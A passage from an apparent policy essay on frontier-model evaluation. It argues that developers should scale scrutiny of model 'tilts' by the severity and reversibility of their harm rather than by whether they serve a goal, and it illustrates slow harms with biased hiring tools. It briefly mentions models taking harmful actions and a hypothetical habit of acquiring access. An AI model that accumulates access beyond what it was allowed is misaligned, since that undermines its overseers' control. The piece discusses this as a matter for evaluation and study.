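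However, the evidence doesn't clearly favor concentrating on goals. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that studies have not shown that deployed frontier models have lasting malign objectives, though models have taken harmful actions associated with that risk. Researchers have measured several tilts in products that millions of people use. A capable system with a lasting malign goal could do far more damage than any of these tilts has done, so it makes sense to prepare for such a system before it appears. But this reasoning depends on how bad the outcome could be, so it applies equally to a tilt that could do comparable damage.

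Developers can therefore base the effort they spend on a behavior on how severe and reversible its harm is, whether or not the behavior serves a goal. OpenAI's framework already comes close to this. According to The Decoder, the risks OpenAI tracks most closely must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria involves a goal. The European code similarly gives weight to how many people a model reaches, whether one harm can trigger others, and how hard the damage is to reverse.

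On this approach, most tilts would get only a quick automatic test. Repeating each flagged comparison with new data would reduce the 14 false alarms to fewer than one on average. More demanding measures, such as delaying a release or bringing in outside auditors, would be reserved for the few tilts that could do severe or lasting harm. Researchers would then spend little time on goblins but would have a reason to investigate a habit of acquiring access before anyone exploited it.

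Slow harms are the hardest to judge this way, because each step may be small and reversible even if the total is not. Suppose many employers use hiring tools that lean slightly against applicants who have taken time off to raise children. Any employer could stop using its tool next month, but after ten years, many of the applicants these tools rejected will have left their professions and lost years they can't recover. If developers judged the harm one month at a time, it would never seem sudden or impossible to remedy. They should estimate how long the tilt could go unnoticed and consider what would be irreversible by then.
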